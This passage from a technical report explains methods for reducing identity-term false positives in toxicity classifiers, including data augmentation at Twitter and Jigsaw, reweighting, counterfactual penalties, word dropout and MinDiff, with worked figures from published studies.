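Suppose a platform's training data looks like the worked example, where 300 of the 1,000 comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 10% of the background. The platform could lower the group's share to 10% by adding 2,000 non-toxic comments that mention the group, so that 300 of 3,000 are toxic. It could also reach 10% by deleting about 220 of the toxic comments, but it would lose most of its examples of abuse that mentions the group.

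The length of the added comments matters because toxic comments tend to be short. Suppose 200 of the 300 toxic comments are among 400 short ones. If all 2,000 additions are long, half of the short comments that mention the group will still be toxic, and the classifier can still treat a short comment with the term as probably abusive. Reducing the toxic share to 10% at both lengths takes 1,600 short additions and 400 long ones. Dixon and colleagues found balancing by length especially important because their network was sensitive to length.

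The same formula gives a rough idea of how Dixon and colleagues divided their additions among identity terms. About 370 of the 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, so reducing that share to the 9.6% target required about 3,200 non-toxic examples. "Homosexual" and "queer" required about 1,100 more between them. The team added 4,620 passages in total, so most of the new text probably concerned these three words.

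### The experiment on Wikipedia comments

The new text came from Wikipedia articles. Dixon and colleagues assumed that published articles were non-toxic, had people label 1,000 samples to check, and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 added passages would have a wrong or doubtful label. Harmless comments from the talk pages would have been closer to the text the classifier had to score, but few of them contained the affected terms, and that shortage had caused the bias.

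The researchers then trained three versions of the same neural network. The baseline used only the 127,820 rated comments. The mitigated version added the 4,620 passages chosen to balance the terms. The control version added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages, to test whether any extra text would have had the same effect. They trained each version ten times, because training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different classifiers.

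| | Baseline | Random passages | Balancing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Implied average gap in false positive rate | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Implied average gap in false negative rate | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

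The two rows of implied gaps assume that the published sums cover all ten training runs. They probably do, because one term can add at most 1 to an equality difference and the paper's charts list 50 terms, so a single run could not produce a sum of 74. Dividing the sums by 500 (ten runs times 50 terms) then gives the average distance between a term's error rate and the overall rate.

On this reading, a term's false positive rate was typically 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the change and 11 points after it. This is a real improvement for additions equal to less than 4% of the training set, but most of the gap remained. In the control, adding random passages from the same source brought no improvement, so it is fairly clear that the identity terms in the added text caused it.

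On the general test set, AUC fell by only 0.001. That is reassuring about overall quality but, as before, reveals little about the bias.

Adding only non-toxic examples of "gay" risks making the classifier miss abuse that contains the word. The false negative equality difference fell, which means the share of abuse the classifier missed became more similar across terms. This doesn't show whether the classifier missed more abuse overall. If it had missed ten percentage points more for every term, the equality difference would have stayed the same. The higher AUC on the template sentences, half of which are toxic, is better evidence that the classifier could still tell abuse from harmless text.

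The experiment's main weakness is that it tested for bias only on template sentences. It therefore shows that added text can weaken the link between a word and a high score, but not how many fewer harmless comments a website would wrongly flag. Separate evidence covers how Perspective's live models changed.

### How Twitter searched for its problem words

Yee and colleagues tried a similar remedy on Twitter's model for marginal abuse, using keywords drawn from the model's past mistakes.

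To find the keywords, they took English tweets that annotators had labeled between April and August 2021 and applied the threshold Twitter used to stop recommending a tweet. They compared the results with the human labels to identify false positives, then trained a second, much simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was a false positive.

This simple model represented each tweet by its words, giving a word more weight if it was frequent in the tweet and less if many other tweets contained it. The researchers excluded words that appeared in more than 5% of tweets or in fewer than 0.02%, which left 6,313. The model gave each word a coefficient, and a large positive coefficient meant that tweets with the word were more likely to be false positives. Yee and colleagues read the 350 words with the largest coefficients and sorted them into themes by hand.

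Many were identity terms that Jigsaw already tested, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Others were missing from Jigsaw's list, including "girl", "Jew" and "religion". The search also turned up several kinds of words that a list of identity terms would never contain:

- insults that some of the people they target have reclaimed, such as "fat"
- "racist" and "privileged", which people often use when they object to prejudice
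- countries and regions, such as Ethiopia and Palestine
- political labels, politicians' names and sexual terms
- swear words used for grammar or emphasis, as in "I saw his ass at the store yesterday", a construction from African American English

The method treated the annotators' labels as correct, so if they mistook a reclaimed insult for abuse, it counted the model's flag as a success and the word looked unproblematic. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are probably biased too, particularly for reclaimed speech and African American English.

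### Why the training data lacked harmless tweets

Twitter's way of choosing tweets for labeling made the shortage worse. The high-scoring sample supplied 39,018 of the 47,193 abusive tweets in the training set, or 83%, but only 19% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the other harmless tweets came from the random sample, where any particular keyword is rare.

Suppose 2,000 tweets contain a particular word and 100 of them, or 5%, are abusive. The high-scoring sample includes 60 of the abusive tweets and 60 harmless ones that the model scored too high. The random sample, which is 1% of all tweets, adds 1 abusive tweet and 19 harmless ones with the word. The training set then contains 61 abusive and 79 harmless tweets with the word, so 44% of them are abusive. A model trained on this data will probably overestimate how often the word signals abuse.

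Yee and colleagues therefore randomly sampled more tweets that contained a keyword. The keywords covered identity terms, reclaimed speech, possible objections to prejudice, countries, and swear words used for grammar or emphasis; the researchers left political and sexual terms for later work. For each keyword, they added half as many tweets as there were harmless tweets with that keyword already in the training set. The 46,414 new tweets enlarged the training set by 9%.

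Some of these tweets were abusive, whereas the Wikipedia passages were all harmless. The published counts by label are 7,987 abusive and 36,039 non-abusive tweets, which leaves about 2,400 unaccounted for. About 18% of the added tweets were therefore abusive, twice the 9% in the original training set.

This limits how far the additions could lower the toxic share. In the worked example, with 300 toxic and 700 harmless comments, Twitter's rule would add 350. If 18% of these were toxic, the toxic share would fall only from 30% to about 27%. Dixon and colleagues' rule would add 2,000 harmless comments and bring the share down to 10%, though Twitter's additions were more faithful to how people really use the words.

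### What changed at Twitter

BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless tweets with a keyword score too high, rose for some keywords and fell for others, and for many it did not improve significantly. To compare the two models as a whole, Yee and colleagues summarized the differences between keywords by the gap between the highest and lowest keyword values, and by the standard deviation across keywords, adjusted for the noise in each keyword's estimate.

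| | Original model | With added tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, gap between best and worst keyword | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| BPSN AUC, adjusted standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Subgroup AUC, gap between best and worst keyword | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| BNSP AUC, gap between best and worst keyword | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| AUC, random tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| PR AUC, random tweets | 0.657 | 0.645 |

Yee and colleagues concluded that the new model was better because every measure of the differences between keywords improved, but they also called the gains minimal. "Minimal" seems the fairer description. The gap in BPSN AUC fell by 0.053, but it depends on only two keywords and can shrink because the best one got worse. The adjusted standard deviation, which uses all the keywords, barely changed. The researchers could not give confidence intervals for either summary, because the usual way of computing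 them is biased for such measures and nobody had worked out a correction for AUCs.

The last row gives PR AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of abuse the classifier catches. When abuse is rare, PR AUC is more sensitive to false positives than ordinary AUC. The drop of 0.012 is smaller than the standard deviation of either estimate (0.017), so it may be due to chance.

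The researchers tried to find out why the additions helped some keywords and not others. They grouped the keywords into eight themes, in case results for single words were too noisy, but the results were still inconsistent. BPSN AUC rose for gender terms but not for potentially insulting words for women. They also found no significant correlation between the change in BPSN AUC and the number of tweets from each source, the share of abusive tweets among the additions, or the growth in examples of the keyword.

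The results were less certain for keywords that appeared in few test tweets. Only 79 test tweets contained "privileged" and 165 contained "lesbian", compared with 1,353 for "gay" and 4,420 for "women", so some of the apparent rises and falls may be noise. The analysis also covered only 33 keywords, too few to detect a weak relationship.

The audit lacked a control like Dixon and colleagues' random passages. All the added tweets came from 1 February 2022, while the original training data ended in September 2021 and the test tweets began on 2 February. The new model was trained on more data and more recent data, and either could have changed its results. A third model, trained on the original data plus 46,414 random tweets from 1 February, would have separated these effects from the effect of the keywords.

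Twitter's result is a better guide than the Wikipedia experiment to what a platform can expect, because it comes from real posts and a model in daily use. But Twitter added few examples, so its result doesn't rule out that adding more could work there. Nobody has published a test of Twitter's model with enough harmless tweets added to make the toxic share of tweets containing each keyword match that of the whole training set.

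### Encyclopedia passages or live posts

Encyclopedia text is free, plentiful and nearly always harmless. But it is written in the third person and in complete sentences, while the comments that classifiers get wrong are often short statements by people about themselves. A classifier can reduce its training errors by learning the style of the new text instead of how the identity term is used. It would then give low toxicity scores to encyclopedic sentences about gay people but still give high scores to "I am a gay man". The improvement on template sentences in the Wikipedia experiment suggests that the classifier there did not learn only the style.

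*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar fault in OpenAI's moderation model, which gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign. The model had probably learned to associate the sign with hate because many of its hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets, where the sign is common.

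A platform's own posts avoid this mismatch, but people have to label them. At Twitter, five annotators read each tweet, so the 46,414 additions took about 232,000 judgments. In the same OpenAI paper, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples reached a PR AUC of 0.417 for hateful content on the company's own traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised it to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labeled samples of that traffic raised it to 0.843. These figures measure how well the model finds hate in general, not its errors on identity terms, and the order of the additions may have affected the size of each gain. Even so, the difference is large enough that a platform with money for labeling should probably spend some of it on its own posts.

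### Template sentences as training data

Developers can also write new examples to correct a specific error. An early version of OpenAI's model confidently classified "black women." as hateful. In response, the company took sentence templates that tended to cause such errors, like "[subject] is selfish", and filled the blank with either a social group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. The templates produced 69,000 artificial examples. Markov and colleagues believe the contrast helps the model learn that neither a negative word nor the name of a group is hateful by itself, only the two together.

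The approach teaches the model that "black" can describe a blanket, but it does not supply harmless sentences about Black people. The researchers report that the examples reduced the bias "to some degree" and that the model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay". They published no false positive rates by group, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Templates can also do harm if developers aim for the wrong balance. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, filled templates with identity terms and had a neural network paraphrase the results. They mixed these sentences with Civil Comments data and drew 50,000 examples from each of four categories: toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without a reference to an identity. Toxicity was equally common whether or not a comment mentioned an identity, which should have kept a classifier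 from associating identity terms with toxicity.

But half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original. After training on the new set, the simplest classifier flagged 10% of the harmless comments that mentioned an identity, up from 3%, and 6% of other harmless comments, up from 1%. The gap between the two groups therefore doubled from two percentage points to four. A more complex network did even worse, flagging 24% and 20% respectively. The simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed the problem.

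This probably happened because a classifier trained on data that is half toxic gives higher scores to everything. A higher threshold might have undone much of the damage, but Reichert and colleagues do not report results for one. Dixon and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only a small amount of text and matching the toxic share for each term to that of the whole set.

### Examples written by language models

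Language models can now write harmless sentences about any group in almost any style, at very little cost, and such sentences are still needed in training data. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a 2026 test of hate speech detectors on machine-written text, reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 that were not hateful. One sample that detectors misclassified began "Gay people are awesome". The paper found many false positives for this group with every detector except one.

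It is hard to know whether a generated sentence is harmless. A model asked for a friendly remark may produce a stereotype, and one asked for hate may refuse or write something mild. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI generated two examples for every labeled one they had and labeled them according to the instructions, so a text counted as safe if the instructions had asked for safe text. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. The researchers suspect that the wrong labels did more harm than the extra text did good, because they already had a large, carefully labeled collection. A platform with almost no labeled data might still benefit from generated examples.

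In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) added about 30,000 generated posts to 1,000 labeled social media posts. In some versions, they specified which kind of identity both the hateful and non-hateful generated posts should be about, partly to counter the link between identity terms and hate. To catch wrong labels, they trained a classifier on the original posts and kept a generated post only if the classifier's label matched the intended one.

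This filter could remove the examples that the new classifier needs. If the 1,000 posts have the usual imbalance, a classifier trained on them will tend to label harmless sentences about gay people as hateful, and the filter will discard those sentences. Developers who use such a filter should therefore check which groups the rejected examples mention.

Simpler methods of producing extra examples often did better than the generative models, and combining the two tended to work best. For hate concerning origin, religion and disability, the added examples improved F1 by more than 10%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hate that the classifier catches. In a 2025 paper, *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, Casula and Tonelli again stress that results can differ greatly between groups, which fits Twitter's experience with keywords.

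The generators in the 2024 experiments were small by current standards. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight newer language models to generate text on a much larger scale. They gave each model a description of a fictional character and asked for the character's positive or negative views about one of 34 groups. Some characters came from a general collection, and others from descriptions of people who had written hateful posts on the forum 4chan. This produced 791,283 usable texts for about $120 in fees and 40 hours on graphics processors, not counting labeling.

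Six automated judges then labeled every text, and at least four had to agree before it counted as hateful. The researchers used these texts to build a training set of 33,726 hateful and 33,726 non-hateful examples, with the two labels balanced within each group. In a check of 400 texts, the judges' label matched the majority label of three human annotators 87% of the time, and 98% of the time when all three annotators agreed.

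A small language model had an average F1 of 28.1 across 12 groups on which it had done badly. Training on about 2,000 examples for the group in question raised this to 55.6, and training on the full set of about 67,000 raised it to 79.9. For gay people the three figures were 18.6, 47.7 and 68.0. The full set was more than thirty times larger, so this comparison alone does not show that examples about one group help with another. When Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, those with more groups and more generators produced better results, although their text and tables give different figures for the improvement.

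The results do not include false positive rates by group, which is a serious gap for a platform worried about false positives. F1 can rise because the classifier catches more hate, even if it also flags more harmless text. The one-to-one balance of hateful and non-hateful texts also caused problems for Reichert and colleagues. A platform could easily change this balance, since the full collection contains more than six non-hateful texts for every hateful one.

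A developer would also have to check what "non-hateful" means. Half of the requests were for negative views, but the judges called only 14% of the texts hateful, so many of the remaining texts probably express dislike of a group without meeting the definition of hate speech. Readers may well find such texts toxic. Adding them to a toxicity classifier's training data as harmless examples would mislabel them.

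Automated judges are also much less reliable on ordinary comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had six language models label 60,668 of the Civil Comments, with each model's threshold set to flag 7.5% of them, the same share as the human raters flagged. The models agreed only weakly with the human labels, with a kappa between 0.24 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of the six found 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Kappa was higher in the check of the generated texts, at 0.73, probably in part because many of those texts were clear cases.

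According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), language models wrote most of the training data for Google's moderation models, but three people rated each selected example and the majority decided its label. The developers then made extra versions with different identity terms and had people remove the bad ones. They had selected 15,000 examples for rating out of more than 130,000, favoring those that an existing model was unsure about. This keeps rating costs down, but an example that the existing model gets confidently wrong, as OpenAI's did with "black women.", is less likely to be selected. Google therefore kept 10% of the high-confidence examples.

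Developers can also combine real comments with generated text. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) used ChatGPT to generate harmless sentences mentioning various groups, then inserted them before or after real comments. The insertion doesn't change whether a comment is toxic, so nobody has to label the result. The paper used these comments to adjust a trained classifier at the time of use, but developers could also add them to training data. However, the inserted sentences mention every group in a category at once, which people rarely do when they write about themselves.

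Instead of training a classifier, some platforms give a general language model written rules, sometimes with examples. These platforms can try to improve the examples in the instructions rather than training data, but doing so can increase false positives. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of them with one type of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another, and nearly all of the increase was false positives. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout. These figures cover posts of all kinds, so they do not show the effect of harmless examples chosen for particular identity terms, which a platform would have to test on its own model.

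### Terms and uses that nobody listed

Developers can only balance the identity terms they know about, and a list that works in one country may not work in another. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that an English list needed changes for the Netherlands, where some of the listed groups, such as Sikhs, rarely featured in hate speech.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such terms in the training data. They took examples with high scores and removed words one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were truly unsafe, and the researchers read the other 3%. One fault of this kind was that the model could classify the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, of which 17 were hateful. These examples came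 from HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test classifiers, which had created a small imbalance when OpenAI used it for training.

Some false positives have no obvious trigger word. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined harmless comments from the Civil Comments dataset that GPT-4o had labeled toxic and found that about half contained no offensive term. Some of these may have mentioned a group, but a search for suspicious words would not explain the errors.

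Words with several meanings cause a different problem. A search of Wikipedia for "black" also returns passages about black holes and black-and-white films. These count toward the balance, but the classifier learns little from them about how people discuss race. Dixon and colleagues hoped to make the method less dependent on single words, and gave "black" and "white" as examples.

Adding more sentences like "I am a Black man" would probably not stop a classifier from flagging reclaimed slurs. Developers would need harmless examples of the slurs themselves, labeled by people who recognise the usage. Even then, a friendly use and an attack can have the same wording, so examples that lower the score for friendly uses also make the classifier more likely to miss attacks.

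## Reweighting examples and penalising unequal scores in training

If developers cannot collect more comments about a group, they can still change how training uses the comments they have. They can weight some comments more heavily, hide identity terms, or add a penalty that grows when the classifier scores groups differently. Most of the tests described here date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

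### Weights instead of new text

Developers can make a comment count as if it appeared twice in the training data by multiplying its error by 2 before adding it to the total that training reduces. They can use such weights to correct the share of toxic comments among those that mention a group.

Suppose n comments mention the group and a share P of them have a given label. Then n × P comments have the label, and the developers want them to count as n × Q, where Q is the target share. Each of them needs the weight

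Weight = (n × Q) / (n × P) = Q / P

In the worked example, 30% of the group's 1,000 comments are toxic, and the target is 10%, the same share as in the background comments. Each non-toxic comment in the group gets a weight of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each toxic one gets 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The 700 non-toxic comments then count as 900 and the 300 toxic ones as 100, so the weighted toxic share is 10%. Background comments keep a weight of 1.

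Reweighting cuts the influence of abusive comments involving the group to a third, so the classifier is trained less strongly to recognise such abuse. Adding 2,000 harmless comments would produce the same share of abusive comments but leave each one at full weight.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, proposed this rule and compared it with adding training text. Like Dixon and colleagues, they accounted for comment length as well as identity terms. Few comments share both the same terms and the same length, so instead of counting toxic comments, they trained a simple model to estimate P from those two features.

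| Data and method | AUC, real comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Wikipedia, added text | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| Wikipedia, weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Civil Comments, ordinary training | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
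| Civil Comments, added text | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Civil Comments, weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

The first two rows repeat Dixon and colleagues' results with the equality differences divided by ten, which supports the reading that the original sums covered ten training runs.

On these measures, reweighting did about as well as adding text, or slightly better, without collecting any new text. On Civil Comments, the gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate, averaged over 50 terms, fell from about 6 percentage points to 0.2. However, the reweighted classifier flagged only 0.1% of all harmless template sentences, compared with 3.5% before, which leaves little room for differences between terms. Zhang and colleagues measured bias only on templates. For real comments they report only the AUC, which fell by 0.006, a small but statistically significant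 loss.

They also prove that training with these weights is equivalent, on average, to training on data in which toxicity is unrelated to identity. The proof assumes that whether a harmless comment was left out of the data depended only on its label and identity terms. The few harmless comments about gay people in the data must therefore be typical of the missing ones. This is doubtful for Wikipedia, where they may mostly be about editing articles. If so, giving them extra weight does not show the classifier other kinds of harmless comment, such as somebody coming out.

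The effect of reweighting also depends on the target share of toxic comments. In Civil Comments, comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic more often than average, so a classifier trained as if the toxic share were the same for all groups may score them too low and miss more abuse.

### When a few comments carry the weight

Weights become extreme when one label is rare. Suppose 100 short comments contain a term and 90 of them are toxic. To bring the toxic share down to 10%, each of the ten harmless comments needs a weight of 9 and each toxic one a weight of about 0.11. The ten harmless comments then make up 90% of the total weight, and a wrong label on any of them counts nine times as much as it would without reweighting.

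A standard way to estimate how much data is effectively lost to uneven weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the worked example it is about 840 out of 1,000 comments, a modest loss, but for the 100 short comments it is only about 12. A large network can memorise so few comments without learning what harmless comments about the group have in common. Developers can cap the weights, but then part of the imbalance remains.

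Relying on a few heavily weighted comments may also explain why Surana's classifier, which gave rare groups extra weight, assigned extremely high scores to more of the harmless comments about white people.

### Asking for equal scores after a swap

Weights act on a whole group of comments. Another approach works on single sentences: if "Some people are gay" scores 0.98 and "Some people are straight" scores 0.02, developers can train the classifier to score them alike. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared three ways of doing this on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments:

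- replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, so that the classifier knows only that the comment mentions some identity
- adding copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged
- penalising the classifier for any difference between its scores for a comment and for a swapped copy

The third method trains the classifier to minimise

Prediction error + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

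Here x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with a different identity term, and g is the classifier's score before the last step converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The sum runs over the training comments. Developers choose λ, and a higher value puts more emphasis on equal scores.

The table shows how each version scored "Some people are ..." with four different endings.

| Method | gay | straight | Muslim | Christian |
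|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Placeholder | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The placeholder made the first three scores equal but too high, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag all three sentences. The placeholder had taken on the negative associations of the terms it replaced. "Christian" was not on the list of terms used in training, so it kept a low score.

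On short, harmless comments from another forum, swapping an identity term changed the score by 0.140 on average after ordinary training. Adding copies of the training comments with the terms swapped only reduced the change to 0.127, while penalising unequal scores reduced it to 0.002. For identity terms left out of training, though, even the strong penalty only reduced the change from 0.091 to 0.076, so a platform that uses this method mostly protects the terms it included.

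### Why some swaps should change the score

"That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. The same goes for "black power" and "white power". Penalising unequal scores in these cases trains the classifier to ignore the word that makes the comment toxic.

Garg and colleagues expected such pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those comments. This made little difference. The network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity terms, so it also treated them alike in toxic comments.

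As a result, the classifier missed more toxic comments. Among test comments with identity terms, the classifier with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. For 27 of the 83, one researcher judged that swapping the identity term should have changed the score. The most likely explanation for the other 56 is that the penalty lowered scores for comments with identity terms in general.

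A mild penalty did better on balance than a strong one. With λ at 0.05, the average difference between two terms' false positive rates fell from 8.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and the difference in false negative rates fell from 8.2 to 7.8. With λ at 5, the false positive difference fell to 4.1, but the false negative difference rose to 11.2.

Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, found a similar trade-off at LinkedIn. They used a longer, automatically generated list of terms, and penalised changes in score when an identity term was replaced with either another term or a placeholder. The average change in score after a swap fell from 0.0084 to 0.0008. The share of harmless comments wrongly flagged fell from 7.4% to 5.4%, but the share of toxic comments missed rose from 17.3% to 26.7%. Overall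 accuracy still rose slightly because most comments are harmless, but the result is worse for a site that relies on the classifier to catch abuse.

Swapping also ignores other differences between comments about different groups. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, distinguish comments directed at a group from comments that describe something. "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" is directed, and raters labeled it toxic. "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" is descriptive and harmless, but Perspective classified both as toxic. If one group attracts more directed comments than another, swapping the group's name does not teach the classifier this distinction.

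Balashankar and colleagues therefore trained on template sentences that varied both the group and the intent. They penalised score differences between groups, rewarded score differences between directed and descriptive versions, and gave extra weight to combinations of group and intent that an earlier classifier had often got wrong. They report accuracy gains of 2% to 7% across the identity groups. This method seems to address the problem better than equalising scores alone, but it requires templates for every distinction that matters.

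### Deleting identity terms and their companions

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tested whether deleting identity terms from the training data would stop a classifier from associating them with abuse. They used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on large amounts of general text. After further training on the Wikipedia comments, BERT flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Deleting the identity terms from the comments did not reduce these errors.

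Their explanation is that BERT already encodes which words tend to occur together. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" often appears near slurs and words such as "homophobia" and "sexuality". With "gay" removed, the classifier still learns to associate those nearby words with abuse, and it treats "gay" much like them when the word appears later.

Panda and colleagues therefore also removed the words that tend to appear with identity terms, a method they call word dropout. They calculated how much more often each word in the training data appeared with an identity term than chance would predict, and blanked out the words above a cutoff.

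| | Average false positive rate, templates | Average false positive rate, real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random 30% of words deleted | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Identity terms and companions deleted | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Word dropout cut false positives on the templates by more than 60% for "gay" and "homosexual". The exact size of the improvement for "gay" is unclear because the paper gives two figures after the change, 38% in the text and 18% beside a chart. For real comments containing "homosexual", the false positive rate fell from 8.2% to 3.5%.

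Average accuracy on real comments with identity terms nevertheless fell by about 0.9 percentage points. There were fewer false positives, so the classifier probably missed more abuse, which is unsurprising because the deleted companions included slurs. The real comments also provide little evidence for some terms, because the averages include terms with as few as ten test comments.

### MinDiff and Google's products

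Google researchers developed a penalty that works on groups of scores instead of pairs of sentences, so it needs no swapped text. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested an early version on an unnamed Google classifier that predicts whether content breaks a product's policy. The groups were users who had shared demographic information, so the results concern who posted the content, not which words it contained.

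The penalty was the correlation between group membership and score among harmless examples. With the original simple model and no penalty, one group's false positive rate was 2.62 times that of other users. Switching to a better model, a small neural network, reduced the ratio to 1.44, which was more than half of the total improvement. Adding the penalty reduced it further to 1.05.

For a second group, the ratio fell to 1.11 but the group's own false positive rate did not fall. The rate for everyone else must therefore have risen, so the classifier became more equal without helping anyone in the group. A platform should check the rates as well as the ratio.

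Two sets of scores can have zero correlation with group membership and still differ in shape. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with a measure of the difference between whole distributions, called maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. They named the general approach MinDiff. The classifier then minimises

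Prediction error + λ × MMD(harmless background scores, harmless group scores)

To calculate MMD, the training program gives every pair of scores a similarity, which is 1 if they are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart. It then adds the average similarity within the background to the average within the group, and subtracts twice the average between the two. Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and two harmless group comments score 0.4 and 0.5. With the similarity function Prost and colleagues used, the average is 0.68 within each set (counting each score's similarity to itself) and 0.005 between them, so MMD is about 1.36. If the group's comments also scored 0.1 and 0.2, MMD would be 0.

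If the two distributions match exactly, the false positive rates are equal at every threshold, which none of the AUC-based metrics can guarantee. In another unnamed Google classifier, the ratio of false positive rates was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD, with no loss of performance on the main task. With MMD, harmless content from the protected group was still almost three times as likely to be flagged.

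*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which uses MinDiff as a comparison method in a study of closed language models, describes one version of the penalty that matches the scores of all examples and others that match only the scores of examples with a particular label. Matching all scores would be a mistake in the worked example, because 30% of the group's comments are toxic, compared with only 10% of the background's. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) applies the penalty to positive examples, which in moderation would be toxic comments, to reduce differences between groups in how often abuse is missed.

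The penalty can also fail if a large model memorises its training labels. All harmless training comments then score near 0 whatever group they mention, so the penalty vanishes, but the gap between groups can remain on new comments. Developers can check for this by measuring the gap on comments they kept out of training. A platform that only sends text to a closed model can't use the method because it doesn't control the training.

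Prost and Beutel (2020) use toxic comments as the running example in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, a Google blog post. They report that Google had launched improvements in "several classifiers at Google that moderate content quality", but they don't name the classifiers or give their error rates, so the post is not evidence that Perspective used MinDiff. According to TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview*, the product owner should choose the balance between fairness and performance "deliberately".

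### Jigsaw's 2019 contest

Jigsaw also asked outsiders for ideas, in a 2019 contest on the data science site Kaggle that drew more than 3,000 teams. They trained classifiers on Civil Comments, and the scoring rule rewarded both overall quality and low bias. The formula survives as code in mlebench, a collection of past Kaggle contests:

Score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × (M(subgroup AUC) + M(BPSN AUC) + M(BNSP AUC))

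Each M is an average over nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. It is a power mean, which gives the worst groups more influence than an ordinary average does:

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

Suppose eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75. The ordinary average is 0.928 and M is 0.908. Raising the ninth group to 0.85 adds 0.011 to the ordinary average but 0.027 to M, so teams had good reason to work on their lowest-scoring group.

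According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT models and weighted the training data by identity. It is hard to tell how much the weighting contributed, because a classifier built on a better language model improves on all four parts of the score even if its developers do nothing about bias. The final scores were also close together. *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (clist.by, 2019) lists 0.947 for fourth place and 0.934 for place 1,034. Every part of the score is an AUC, so a high place did not show that a classifier had similar false positive rates across groups at any particular threshold.

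### Correcting the labels instead

All these methods treat the training labels as correct. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic debiasing with changing the labels, using 86,000 tweets and RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

They first tried to stop the classifier from relying on suspect words. They trained it alongside a crude model that saw only those words, so that the classifier would learn from the rest of the tweet, and then discarded the crude model. When they applied this to swear words, the false positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but the rate on tweets with inoffensive identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

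One automatic method worked better for identity terms. Training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for the classifier reduced the false positive rate for these terms to 6.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

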